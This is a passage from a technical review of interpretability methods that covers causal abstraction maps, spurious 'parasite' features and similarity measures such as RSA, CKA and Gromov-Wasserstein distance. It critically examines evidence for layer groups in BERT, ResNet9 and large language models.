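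This restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and the evidence for that is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but cites small recurrent networks that do. Benchmarks also encourage more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on MIB's scores for causal variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections, though a higher score from a more flexible map doesn't necessarily mean that the map describes the model better.

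Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, since a lookup table should fail on entries it has never seen. The result can depend heavily on which parts of the inputs are new. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map succeeded on language models with random weights when the test sentences were new but names could recur. When all the test names were new, the map failed on the random model and still worked perfectly on the trained one. MIB's private test set for this task also has new names. Chang and colleagues used separate multiple-choice questions for each set, but the answer letters come from the same alphabet, so their test is closer to the weaker one, in which names could recur.

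### Spurious matches with linear maps

Using only linear maps doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and later layers ignore it. The second, n, makes the next verb plural if it is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n = −1. We can also describe the layer with g and r = n − 2g, an invertible linear change of coordinates. A masculine base has g = −1 and r = 1. If we replace g with 1 from a feminine source, keep r fixed, and convert back, then n = r + 2g = 3 and the verb becomes plural. Every swap that changes the gender therefore supports the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", even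 though the network does not follow it.

The researchers found this false rule in a real language model, Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The causal model has a variable for carrying the one, so giving 27 + 64 the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find this variable, but interventions using the slightly more flexible map controlled the answer well. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, about the same as when they deleted two random dimensions. The model may have compensated for the deletion, but it probably doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry.

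PLOT's strength setting, λ, creates a similar risk. In the example with g and n, an ordinary swap along a single direction tilted 6 degrees from g towards n barely changes n. With λ = 8, a value Chang and colleagues allowed in all three tasks, n rises from −1 to about 0.7 and the verb becomes plural, but g reaches about 15, far outside its normal range. Researchers using PLOT should therefore report λ and check that the altered activations stay within the range the network normally produces. Deleting the chosen directions, as in the Llama experiment, would also show whether the network depends on them.

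### Starting from a hypothesis

PLOT needs a causal model, whereas distances between layers need only the activations. PLOT also cannot leave a variable unmatched. Even in the unbalanced version, every variable must send its mass to some site, so PLOT will propose a site for a variable that the network never computes. Only a low IIA on the test pairs can reveal this mistake. A high IIA doesn't rule out a different causal model, since the small XOR networks had several valid explanations.

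The two approaches could work well together on the chained modular sums. In Gao and colleagues' Model L, PLOT should place c1 at the output of the first block. GW distance could not distinguish that output from a layer storing b. In Model E, probes left it unclear whether the network forms c1. A handle that passed tests on new inputs would be the first direct evidence that the network uses c1.

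## Easy and hard features trained together: what similarity measures miss

Distances between layers depend on how far apart the activations for different inputs are. A variable can be essential to a network's answers but have little effect on those distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studied this in networks trained to compute unrelated variables from the same input.

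### Two features in one layer

In the main experiment, the input is a list of a few dozen zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of one input, which the researchers repeated in four positions. The hard feature is

(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

where W, X, Y and Z are four other inputs. It is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The remaining inputs are noise. A fully connected network with four hidden layers gives each feature its own output. After training on 4,096 examples, it got both features right on every held-out input.

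The network reads each feature from the last hidden layer with a weighted sum, so the two features have the same role there. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the layer represents each feature by running a linear probe in reverse. They predicted the activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of the total variance that the prediction explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

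The network does use that 5%. Shifting the activations along the direction between the average activations for the hard feature's two values flipped the hard answer on every test input without changing the easy answers. Flipping the easy answers took a larger shift, because the activations for the hard feature's two values are closer together.

A researcher who simplified the layer by keeping only its top principal components could easily lose the hard feature. With the top two, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. A plot of the top two components shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature.

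### Which networks look alike

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on different pairs of features, with five random starts per pair. They compared the networks' last hidden layers using RSA, which correlates two layers' tables of distances. Ideally, networks that compute the same two features would be the most similar, followed by those that share one feature.

Two networks that both computed hard features looked less like each other than either looked like a network that computed only easy ones. The follow-up found that a network trained on one easy and one hard feature looked much like networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard feature alone. Cosine distances gave similar results to Euclidean ones.

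RSA can therefore make two networks look similar when one computes something the other doesn't, or different when they compute exactly the same thing.

### Why the easy feature dominates

Learning order partly explains the gap, since networks usually learn easy features first. Training the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

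There are also more ways to represent a hard feature. The table compares two constructions that the small networks used for XOR, the two-input version of the hard feature. One uses "x or y" and "x and y", and the other uses "x but not y" and "y but not x".

| x, y | XOR | First network's layer | Second network's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
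| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both networks compute XOR perfectly, and each has a layer that represents an input as two numbers. XOR is the first number minus the second in one network, and the sum of the two numbers in the other. In both layers, XOR explains only a third of the variance. The rest separates inputs that have the same XOR value, and the pair of inputs it separates differs between the networks. So the representational similarity analysis (RSA) score between the layers is −0.79. The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) objective is 0 because GW can match an input in one network to a different input in the other, and with the inputs matched this way, the two layers have the same shape.

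To allow for such alternatives, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs that the hard feature depends on, which captures any function of those inputs. A large gap between the easy and hard features remained when the network learned both together, but it disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first. They conclude that learning order and the variety of possible representations together explain the gap. However, in an untrained network, these combinations already explained more variance than the easy feature did, so some of what they capture may be leftover input rather than steps in the computation.

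A feature's prevalence also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, and one of each kind had the value 1 in only 10% of examples instead of 50%. The rarer features explained less variance. If the activations for a feature's two values are equally far apart in both cases, a 10:90 split alone reduces the variance to 36% of that of an even split. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute the difference partly to common features effectively receiving more training updates.

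The bias is hard to predict for a new network. In transformers, features usually explained more variance in the decoder if the network had to output them earlier or if they had more possible values. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented an object's colour most strongly, but ResNets represented its shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. Training with one common optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons) even produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end.

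### What this means for distances between layers

The link between variance and distance follows from the formula for a squared distance, which *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses to show that RSA depends only on inner products:

‖x_i − x_i'‖² = x_i · x_i + x_i' · x_i' − 2 x_i · x_i'

Subtract the mean activation from every input and average over all pairs. The first two terms each average to the total variance V. The last averages to zero, because the centred activations sum to zero. So

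average of ‖x_i − x_i'‖² = 2V

The same calculation applies to the part of the activations that a feature explains, so a feature that explains 5% of the variance contributes 5% of the mean squared distance.

Suppose a layer has a total variance of 1, of which the easy feature explains 50%, the hard feature 5%, and unrelated variation 45%. Let the unrelated part cover so many directions that it adds about 0.9 to every squared distance. When a feature has two equally common values, inputs that differ in it are further apart by four times its variance, which is 2 for the easy feature and 0.2 for the hard one. The squared distances are then

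| | Same hard value | Different hard value |
|---|---|---|
| Same easy value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Different easy value | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The average is 2, as it should be. We can now compare this layer with a copy that lacks one of the features, as a layer might before the network has computed that feature.

| Full layer compared with | GW objective (0 = same) | RSA (1 = same) | Linear CKA (1 = same) |
|---|---|---|---|
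| a copy without the hard feature | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| a copy without the easy feature | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, but adding the easy feature changes the GW objective about 70 times as much as adding the hard one. A stage that computes a variable like the hard feature could therefore be almost invisible in a heatmap, especially if other things change between the same layers.

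This is an inference from the variance figures, since neither paper by Lampinen and colleagues measured GW distances between layers. Real stages may be easier or harder to detect than the example suggests. If a layer drops W, X, Y and Z after computing their sum, losing those inputs also changes the distances. In a transformer's residual stream, the inputs usually remain, so the small addition may be the only change.

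Conversely, a heatmap could show a boundary where the network computes nothing new. During training, the variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving. If the variance of an already computed variable grew in the same way from one layer to the next, it could produce such a boundary.

Agreement between measures doesn't rule out these mistakes. Gahtan and colleagues found that GW and CKA gave similar results for the layers in language models, but both measures depend heavily on high-variance features, so both could miss the same stage. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA weights each direction by the variance it explains.

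With a synthetic task, researchers can check for this problem by calculating how much variance each known variable explains in each layer. In Model L, Gao and colleagues' network with known stages, the first block outputs c1, which it has to compute, and b, which comes straight from the input. If b explains most of the variance in that layer, the layer's GW distances mainly reflect b.

### The same function with different distances

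A feature's variance can change without affecting the network's answers. Suppose a layer stores two features in one neuron each, with equal variance. Tripling the first neuron's activations and dividing its output weight by three leaves the answers unchanged but raises the first feature's share of the variance from 50% to 90%. Replacing the original neuron with nine copies, each with a ninth of its output weight, has the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that both RSA and CKA respond to such duplication, even when it is irrelevant to the task.

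Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the full range of possibilities for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linearities. Such a network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

and its hidden representation is W₁x. Since W₂ can undo any invertible change to W₁, the hidden layer can take on almost any arrangement that preserves the information needed for the task. To illustrate this, they arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

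Some conditions remove this freedom. Among networks that fit the data equally well, those with the smallest total squared weights all have the same table of similarities between inputs, determined completely by the training data. Braun and colleagues also show that a network must use a task-specific representation to be robust to random changes in its weights, but not to be robust to noisy inputs. Gao and colleagues strongly penalised large weights during training, which may have made their distances more meaningful. But the theorem covers only linear networks, and a task-specific representation can still give features very unequal variance.

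*Homomorphic encryption* is a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the corresponding step of the original computation. The encryption is meant to prevent anyone without the key from learning anything about the intermediate values. Lampinen and colleagues use this extreme example to show that a system can compute with variables that no simple analysis of its activations would find. They don't suggest that neural networks work this way, and they note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The need for efficiency may also push neural networks towards simpler representations.

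Sufficiently strong similarity guarantees that two representations can support the same tasks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity in terms of reconstructing the whole input, and proves that it implies similarity for every task determined by that input. The reverse does not hold, because two networks can discard different irrelevant details. An RSA of 0.99 is much weaker evidence that two representations can support the same tasks, since the missing part in the example above was the entire hard feature.

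### Testing measures against known differences

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging similarity measures by the standards of a statistical test. A measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough not to respond to changes that don't.

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from a layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between networks trained from different random starts. A linear probe, trained on what remained of the layer, classified the sentiment of film reviews. For the last layer, the probe's accuracy started at 80%, with chance at 50%.

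| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

*Orthogonal Procrustes* rotates one layer's activations as close as possible to the other's and measures the remaining difference. *Projection-weighted CCA* finds correlated directions in the two layers. It was the most sensitive measure here but failed the specificity test. By this measure, a layer differed more from the same layer in a network with a different random initialization than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better on that test.

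Ding and colleagues explain CKA's weakness using the example of layers that vary along the same directions but by different amounts. CKA then depends on products of variances, so the largest products dominate. The team found Procrustes the most consistent overall, but none of the three measures reliably predicted how networks with different random starts would perform on several sets of unusual inputs.

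*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text or images. Their benchmark has six tests.

| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | rate models as less similar when their accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | rate models as less similar when their individual predictions differ more |
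| Label randomisation | separate models trained on true labels from those trained on random ones |
| Shortcut affinity | separate models according to how far their training data let them rely on a planted shortcut |
| Augmentation | separate models trained with different amounts of altered data |
| Layer monotonicity | rate nearby layers as more similar than distant ones |

No measure did best everywhere. The table shows selected ranks out of 24.

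| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Difference between similarity tables | 8 | 18 | 15 |
| Multi-scale intrinsic distance | 17 | 21 | 17 |

GW is not among the 24, but the multi-scale intrinsic distance, which Gao and colleagues describe as a lower bound on GW, did poorly in all three domains. That is a reason to test GW in the same way before relying on it, though a lower bound can miss differences that GW would detect.

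Of the six tests, layer monotonicity comes closest to finding abstraction stages. For the image network ResNet18, the correlation between similarity and closeness of layers was 0.97 for RSA, 0.87 for CKA, zero for the intrinsic distance and −0.33 for the difference between similarity tables. But a measure could get a perfect score if its similarity values fell steadily with the number of layers in between, without revealing any boundaries between stages. The other five tests use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues caution that they cannot fully control what their models learn, so two models in the same group might work differently inside.

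Another approach defines similarity by what a network can do with a representation. In *stitching*, researchers feed one layer's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of a network and measure the accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that this can fail a basic check. When they stitched layers within a single network, the method rated a layer as most similar to itself in only 64% of cases for a ResNet and 24% for a vision transformer. The trained map could lead to the right answers through activations unlike any the network normally produces. Fitting the map to reproduce the target layer's activations, instead of training it for accuracy, fixed the problem.

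### What can be decoded and how neurons encode it

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) criticise RSA and CKA on different grounds in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They argue that these measures describe what can be decoded from a whole population of neurons but not how the computation is divided among the neurons.

Researchers trained convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and added a penalty to some that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The table compares networks with and without the penalty to a baseline, with results averaged over 20 random starts.

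| Similarity to baseline | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| GW similarity between neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the GW score changed significantly. The networks trained with the penalty also used more specialised pathways for each digit and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images, at 28.2% compared with 31.8% without it.

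This result doesn't show that GW distances between layers, as Gao and colleagues use them, would detect the change. Bertram and colleagues use neurons as the points, not inputs, which suits GW better because nobody knows in advance which neurons in two networks correspond. With inputs as the points, GW would probably have missed the difference, because the high RSA indicates that distances between inputs had hardly changed.

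Bertram and colleagues also designed the experiment to change the property that GW between neurons measures. They acknowledge that the penalty altered both how neurons cluster and how sharply individual neurons respond, and that nobody has yet validated their measure against known differences in circuits. They conclude that their results limit the conclusions that RSA and CKA can support but do not invalidate either measure.

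### The case for analysing representations

Lampinen and colleagues also defend the analysis of representations. The features that dominate the variance do affect the network's answers, so finding them reveals something real about the network. Networks trained on both features resemble networks trained only on the easy one because they share part of the computation. The biases can affect what a network learns later. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a layer that held both features, with both equally predictive of the new label. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

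The researchers doubt that a new similarity measure alone would solve the problem. Ignoring variance altogether would create another bias, because most directions in a layer are noise. In the network with two outputs, the answers depend on only two dimensions of the last hidden layer. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons, is also vulnerable because it relies on measures that variance affects.

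Interventions give stronger evidence, but researchers often choose what to intervene on by looking for strong signals in the activations, so they may never test a weak one. A large intervention on one feature can also override the effect of another, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a complete description of the network's behaviour and checking which representations account for each part of it. In their experiment, this check would quickly show that the easy feature cannot explain the second output. The approach is much harder to apply to a language model because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

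## Layer groups in language and image models without ground truth

Gao and colleagues also used GW distance to look for groups of layers in two networks trained on real data. They tested BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and a small image classifier. Nobody knows which intermediate variables these networks compute, so the researchers needed other evidence that the groups were meaningful.

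### Two groups of blocks in BERT

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 12-block BERT on Yelp reviews and another on SST2, a smaller set of sentences labelled by sentiment. The first reached 97.87% accuracy and the second reached 92.4%. The team compared only the outputs of the 12 blocks, which all come from the residual stream, so the comparison avoids the mixture of component types that shaped the heatmap of Model L.

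On Yelp, the first large difference appeared at block 9. Spectral clustering gave two groups, blocks 1 to 8 and blocks 9 to 12, although the researchers saw two or three by eye. On SST2, the change came at blocks 10 and 11, and block 12 formed a group by itself.

The groups developed during fine-tuning. On Yelp, all the blocks were similar at first. After 300 training steps the last block differed from the others, and blocks 9 to 11 began to differ between about 3,000 and 15,000 steps. The mean GW distance between blocks rose slowly, then quickly as accuracy improved. Gao and colleagues compare this to grokking, but the BERT model went through its training data only once, so it had little chance to memorise the examples first.

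Three runs with different random seeds produced roughly the same groups. However, all three probably started from the same pretrained weights, so this is weaker evidence than finding the same groups in three networks trained from scratch.

The most likely change at block 9 is that the reviews began to separate by sentiment. Splitting into two clusters would change the histogram of distances between reviews. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the histograms for blocks 8 and 9 was 1.58, while no two consecutive blocks of the pretrained model differed by more than 0.11. But block 8 may already encode sentiment in a direction with little variance, and block 9 may only amplify it. Larger activations at block 9 could also have changed the histogram, because the researchers compared raw distances. Linear probes for sentiment at each block would help distinguish these explanations, and swapping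 activations between positive and negative reviews would show where later blocks use sentiment.

A separate check showed no sign of a boundary at block 9. For three reviews in a batch of 16, Gao and colleagues compared the five nearest neighbours at the input to the first block with the five nearest after each block. They measured overlap as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists. The overlap averaged 0.26 or 0.27 for each review, while choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.21. After the first block, the overlap for the three reviews was already down to 0.25, 0.11 and 0. These neighbours come from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so the check is weak evidence for or against a boundary.

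The pretrained BERT showed no major differences between blocks. Gao and colleagues find this unsurprising because its accuracy on Yelp was at chance, but that accuracy almost certainly reflects an untrained classification layer on top. The model underneath had already learned to fill in missing words, a much harder task than judging sentiment. Either it does this without distinct stages, or GW distance between blocks does not reveal them.

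Clear groups weren't necessary for good performance either. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of BERT with 25%, 70% and 95% of the weights removed. Sparser models had smaller differences between their blocks, but the sparsest still classified 96.22% of Yelp reviews correctly.

### The same pattern, read in opposite ways

CKA found similar groups on Yelp, with more variation inside each one, and most other measures showed no clear groups. Gao and colleagues treat the clearer grouping as evidence for GW. Without ground truth, that argument is circular, because a measure that exaggerates boundaries would also produce clear groups.

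Phang, Liu and Bowman had already used CKA in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) to find an early and a late cluster of layers in RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, across twelve language tasks. Gao and colleagues believe that most of the fitting to the task happens in the later blocks, because these differ from the earlier ones. Phang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the later layers contribute little because they are so similar to each other, and report that the top few can be discarded.

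Both could be right if the important change happens at the start of the late group and the remaining layers add little. But the heatmap is the same either way, so finding out which layers matter requires changing the network.

### Freezing the early blocks

If the task-specific computation is in blocks 9 to 12, fine-tuning only those blocks should work nearly as well as fine-tuning every block. Gao and colleagues tested this on Yelp by freezing the early blocks at their pretrained weights and training the rest, along with a classification layer.

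| Blocks trained | Accuracy (%) | Loss from the latest freezing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.87 | |
| 8 to 12 | 97.47 | 0.40 (blocks 1 to 7) |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43 | 0.04 (block 8) |
| 10 to 12 | 97.19 | 0.24 (block 9) |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70 | 0.49 (block 10) |
| 12 | 93.11 | 3.59 (block 11) |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the later layers are crucial because freezing block 9 causes about six times as large a loss as freezing block 8. The later blocks clearly do matter more for fine-tuning, but the loss keeps growing after block 9 and is by far the largest at block 11, which GW puts in the same group as blocks 9, 10 and 12. If the boundary before block 9 were the important one, freezing block 9 should cause the largest loss.

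The number of trainable weights could explain this pattern even if the layers don't form groups. Each step leaves one fewer block to train, and a single block may have too little capacity to compensate for the frozen ones. Training blocks 5 to 8 and freezing the others would be a useful comparison because it keeps the number of trainable blocks at four, but the paper doesn't include it.

Freezing shows only which blocks need to change when BERT learns to classify reviews. These can differ from the blocks that compute sentiment, because a frozen block still runs and later blocks can depend heavily on its output.

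### Keeping only the first blocks

In another test, Gao and colleagues kept only the first n blocks of the pretrained BERT and trained the shortened model on each dataset. They set n to four for Yelp and two for SST2, the sizes of the late groups they had found with GW.

| Blocks kept | Yelp accuracy (%) | SST2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97.87 | 92.40 |
| 8 | | 90.25 |
| 4 | 97.86 | 90.25 |
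| 2 | | 91.86 |
| 1 | | 83.26 |
| 0 (classification layer only) | 60.3 | 50.92 |

On Yelp, a third of the blocks did as well as all of them, but this is poor evidence for the groups. GW distance had separated the last four blocks from the rest, whereas this test kept the first four, all from the early group. The shortened model therefore has none of the blocks that are supposed to do the task-specific work. The most natural conclusion is that sentiment classification needs little depth and that almost any small set of blocks can learn it.

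The SST2 results are weak evidence for a more charitable reading, that the size of the late group predicts how many blocks the task needs. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the researchers removed blocks, and two blocks did better than four or eight. The scores match fractions of the 872 sentences in SST2's public validation set, where the gap of 1.6 points is 14 sentences. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and could equally have made two blocks look like a good choice.

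### Image layers and a picture of a ship

For images, Gao and colleagues used ResNet9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The trained network classified 91.63% of test images correctly. Its layers formed three or four groups based on GW distances. An untrained copy showed no clear groups, so the architecture alone does not produce them.

Gao and colleagues then measured the distance from each layer to the one before it and compared the changes with the network's representations of one picture of a ship. GW distance first rose noticeably after the third convolution, where the ship's outline became less distinct. It rose again around the fifth, after which the outline had almost disappeared, and at the last, where they think the network gathers information about the class. RSA, CKA, MSID and RSM (the difference between distance tables)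 indicated significant changes at many layers, and they judge GW the most consistent with the ship representations.

This comparison relies on the researchers' visual judgement of one image. A blurred outline doesn't show which variable a layer has computed, and if the network changes gradually, the measures that found changes everywhere were right. Two of the three changes also coincide with a change in layer width, since the fifth convolution doubles the number of channels from 128 to 256 and the last one halves it again. Raw GW distances depend on width, which might explain these two changes. The untrained copy has the same widths, which counts against this explanation, but training can alter how large the activations are in each layer, so normalised distances would still be worth checking.

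### When a few inputs produce the blocks

A group of similar layers can also reflect a handful of unusual inputs. Researchers at Google studied the large blocks that appear in CKA heatmaps of wide or deep image networks. The blocks formed when a network was large relative to its training set, and training on less data made them appear in narrower networks too. Inside a block, one principal component explained most of the variance and barely changed from layer to layer. Removing it before computing CKA nearly eliminated the block. Networks trained from different random starts had fairly similar layers outside the blocks, but each network's block was unique to it.

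The follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traces the component to a small set of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random initialization. Filling an entire image with the colour of its top-left pixel made the activations even larger. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images made the block vanish in all three networks tested this way, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

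A single unusual input can make the linear CKA between two layers high even when they group all the other inputs differently. Suppose a layer places 100 ordinary inputs at two points that are 2 units apart, with 50 inputs at each. The next layer also has two such points but groups the inputs in an unrelated way, so the linear CKA between the layers is 0. If we add one input that both layers place 30 units from the midpoint, at right angles to the line between the points, CKA rises to 0.99.

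The blocks were not necessary for accuracy. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* also reports that applying a penalty during training whenever one principal component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance removed the blocks without reducing accuracy. The blocks do reflect the networks' strong response to background colour, but few researchers would call that an abstraction stage.

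Neither Gao and colleagues nor the two studies of image networks tested whether GW groups survive the removal of dominant inputs or of the top principal component. Other versions of CKA were also sensitive to the dominant images, so there is little reason to assume that GW is not. In the example above, GW is 0 with or without the unusual input, because it can re-match the others. But if the unusual input sits at the midpoint in one layer and 30 away in the next, and the other inputs do not move, the GW objective between the layers is at least 15. By comparison, merging the two groups of ordinary inputs into one point would give at most 2, even though it would erase the only distinction between them. Dividing each layer's distances by their mean still leaves an objective above 5 for the unusual input. One input in 101 could therefore create the most prominent boundary in a GW heatmap.

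A simple test for BERT would be to drop the reviews with the largest activations, recompute the GW distances and see whether the boundary stays at block 9. The image studies covered large networks trained on small datasets, and the papers say that language models need separate study.

### Similar layers in large language models

In language models, single tokens can have the same effect as the dominant images. Gahtan and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the first token of a passage reach about 310 times the usual size at layer 2. Their main measurements average over all tokens in a passage. When they used only the second token, the model's effective depth fell from 1.47 to about 1.14.

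The highest score in the study, 2.30 for Gemma-3-12b, fell below 1.5 in each of four similar checks, which included scaling every token to the same length and removing the top principal components. These layers looked more alike without the extreme values. The opposite happened in the image networks, where the extreme values persisted through the block and hid the differences between its layers. Extreme activations can therefore create false similarity when they persist and false boundaries when they appear suddenly.

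All these checks used CKA. The same study ran a pilot with GW on 256 passages, without these checks. The table gives the pilot's rank correlations over all pairs of layers in three models.

| Rank correlation | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between GW and CKA | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| Between GW and the number of layers apart | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Between CKA and the number of layers apart | −0.48 | −0.89 | −0.82 |

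A negative correlation between GW and CKA means that they agree, since GW measures distance and CKA measures similarity. They agree well in the smallest model and only loosely in OLMo-2-7B. In the two larger models, CKA follows the separation between layers much more closely than GW does. GW may be detecting boundaries that CKA smooths over, or its distances may be noisier, because 256 points are few for such high-dimensional layers and the solver can stop at a local minimum. Repeating the calculation on other passages would help distinguish these explanations. The agreement is good enough for the pilot, which was meant only to check that both measures give the same broad picture.

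Comparing trained models with untrained ones is a better test of whether the similarity between layers reflects learning. Gahtan and colleagues gave the same architectures random weights and measured effective depth as a share of the number of layers. The shares for the trained and random versions never differed by more than 0.018, and both were 0.029 for OLMo-2-13B. A network with random weights has learned no abstractions, so most of the overall similarity between layers comes from accumulation in the residual stream. This doesn't rule out learned boundaries at particular layers, but a copy of the network with random weights should be a standard comparison for any heatmap.

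Even layers that barely change the residual stream contribute something the model needs. Gahtan and colleagues skipped layers of Llama-3.1-8B, starting with those whose output was most similar to their input. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two layers skipped, 10.0 with four and 56.1 with eight. When they instead chose layers by their effect on effective depth, skipping only two raised perplexity to 662.

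### Stages or gradual change?

Gao and colleagues suggest that computation in networks may shift abruptly instead of changing smoothly. Research on large language models supports both descriptions.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Lad and colleagues and by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who divide a transformer's layers into "stages of inference" with sharp changes between them. One sign of a stage is how widely attention spreads, which the paper measures with a *mixing score*. The score is close to 0 when each token attends to only one token, possibly itself, and 1 when it attends equally to all the tokens before it. Mixing often peaks in early layers, but it can also be high in the middle layers of Llama models.

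Another sign of a stage is compression, a stretch of layers in which the residual stream varies in fewer directions. The looped models in the study, which pass the stream through the same layers several times, did not show compression consistently. The paper suggests that these models lack the very large activations that compression requires. If so, this sign depends on the same kind of extreme values that can distort heatmaps.

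Other studies describe steady progress across layers. *Tracing Representation Progression* reports that a transformer's layers are more similar the closer together they are. It also shows that the model's own classifier, applied to a hidden layer, gives its prediction a higher probability the more similar that layer is to the last one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, traced the predictions available at each layer of several language models. The predictions at early layers were mostly very common tokens, which later layers replaced with ones that fitted the context. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first needed more layers than the rest.

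That last result suggests one way to reconcile the two views. Suppose a 12-layer model handles 12 equally common kinds of token, and the representation of each kind changes completely at a different layer. A twelfth of the tokens then change at each layer, so a heatmap averaged over all tokens shows steady drift with no boundary, even though each kind has a sharp one. Measuring distances separately for each kind of token could reveal stages that the average hides.

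The two views also use different measurements. Each layer has its own attention patterns, which can change abruptly from one layer to the next, while the residual stream accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers. A sharp change in what the layers do may therefore appear as a gradual change in the stream.

A network can also combine both kinds of change. Parley's grammar-trained transformers reached the most abstract symbol about halfway through their layers, then refined their prediction. Parley notes that language models progress similarly, from local information in early layers to more abstract features in deeper ones. Early in training, his transformers used only short-range statistics and only their first layers were active, so even a simple network's stages can depend on how long it has trained.

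Shah and Khosla offer evidence that deeper models spread over several layers what a shallower model does in one. When they matched two language models of different sizes, layers tended to map to neighbouring layers at a similar relative depth. This orderly pattern is stronger evidence than the spreading, which the method requires. The smaller Llama model has 16 layers and the larger one 28, so each layer of the smaller model must share its mass among at least two layers of the larger. Combining layers also improves the correlation with the real activations regardless of which layers are combined. Shuffling the matches between layers reduced the correlation from 0.558 to 0.510, which is still slightly better than using each layer's single best partner.

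### What real models add

Model L has only 3,481 possible inputs, all equally common, so researchers can measure its layers on a representative sample of them. With a real model, researchers have to choose the inputs, and their choice affects which layers group together. According to *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, networks trained on everyday photographs produced similar heatmaps for slightly corrupted photographs but very different ones for medical images, even though the weights were the same. A paper that reports layer groups should therefore show how they change with other data.

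Real data is also uneven. Common words, plain backgrounds and passages with unusual tokens can account for much of the variance, and a variable that matters in only a few inputs contributes little to any average distance. In the modular sums, the designer avoided this problem by making every value of c1 equally frequent.

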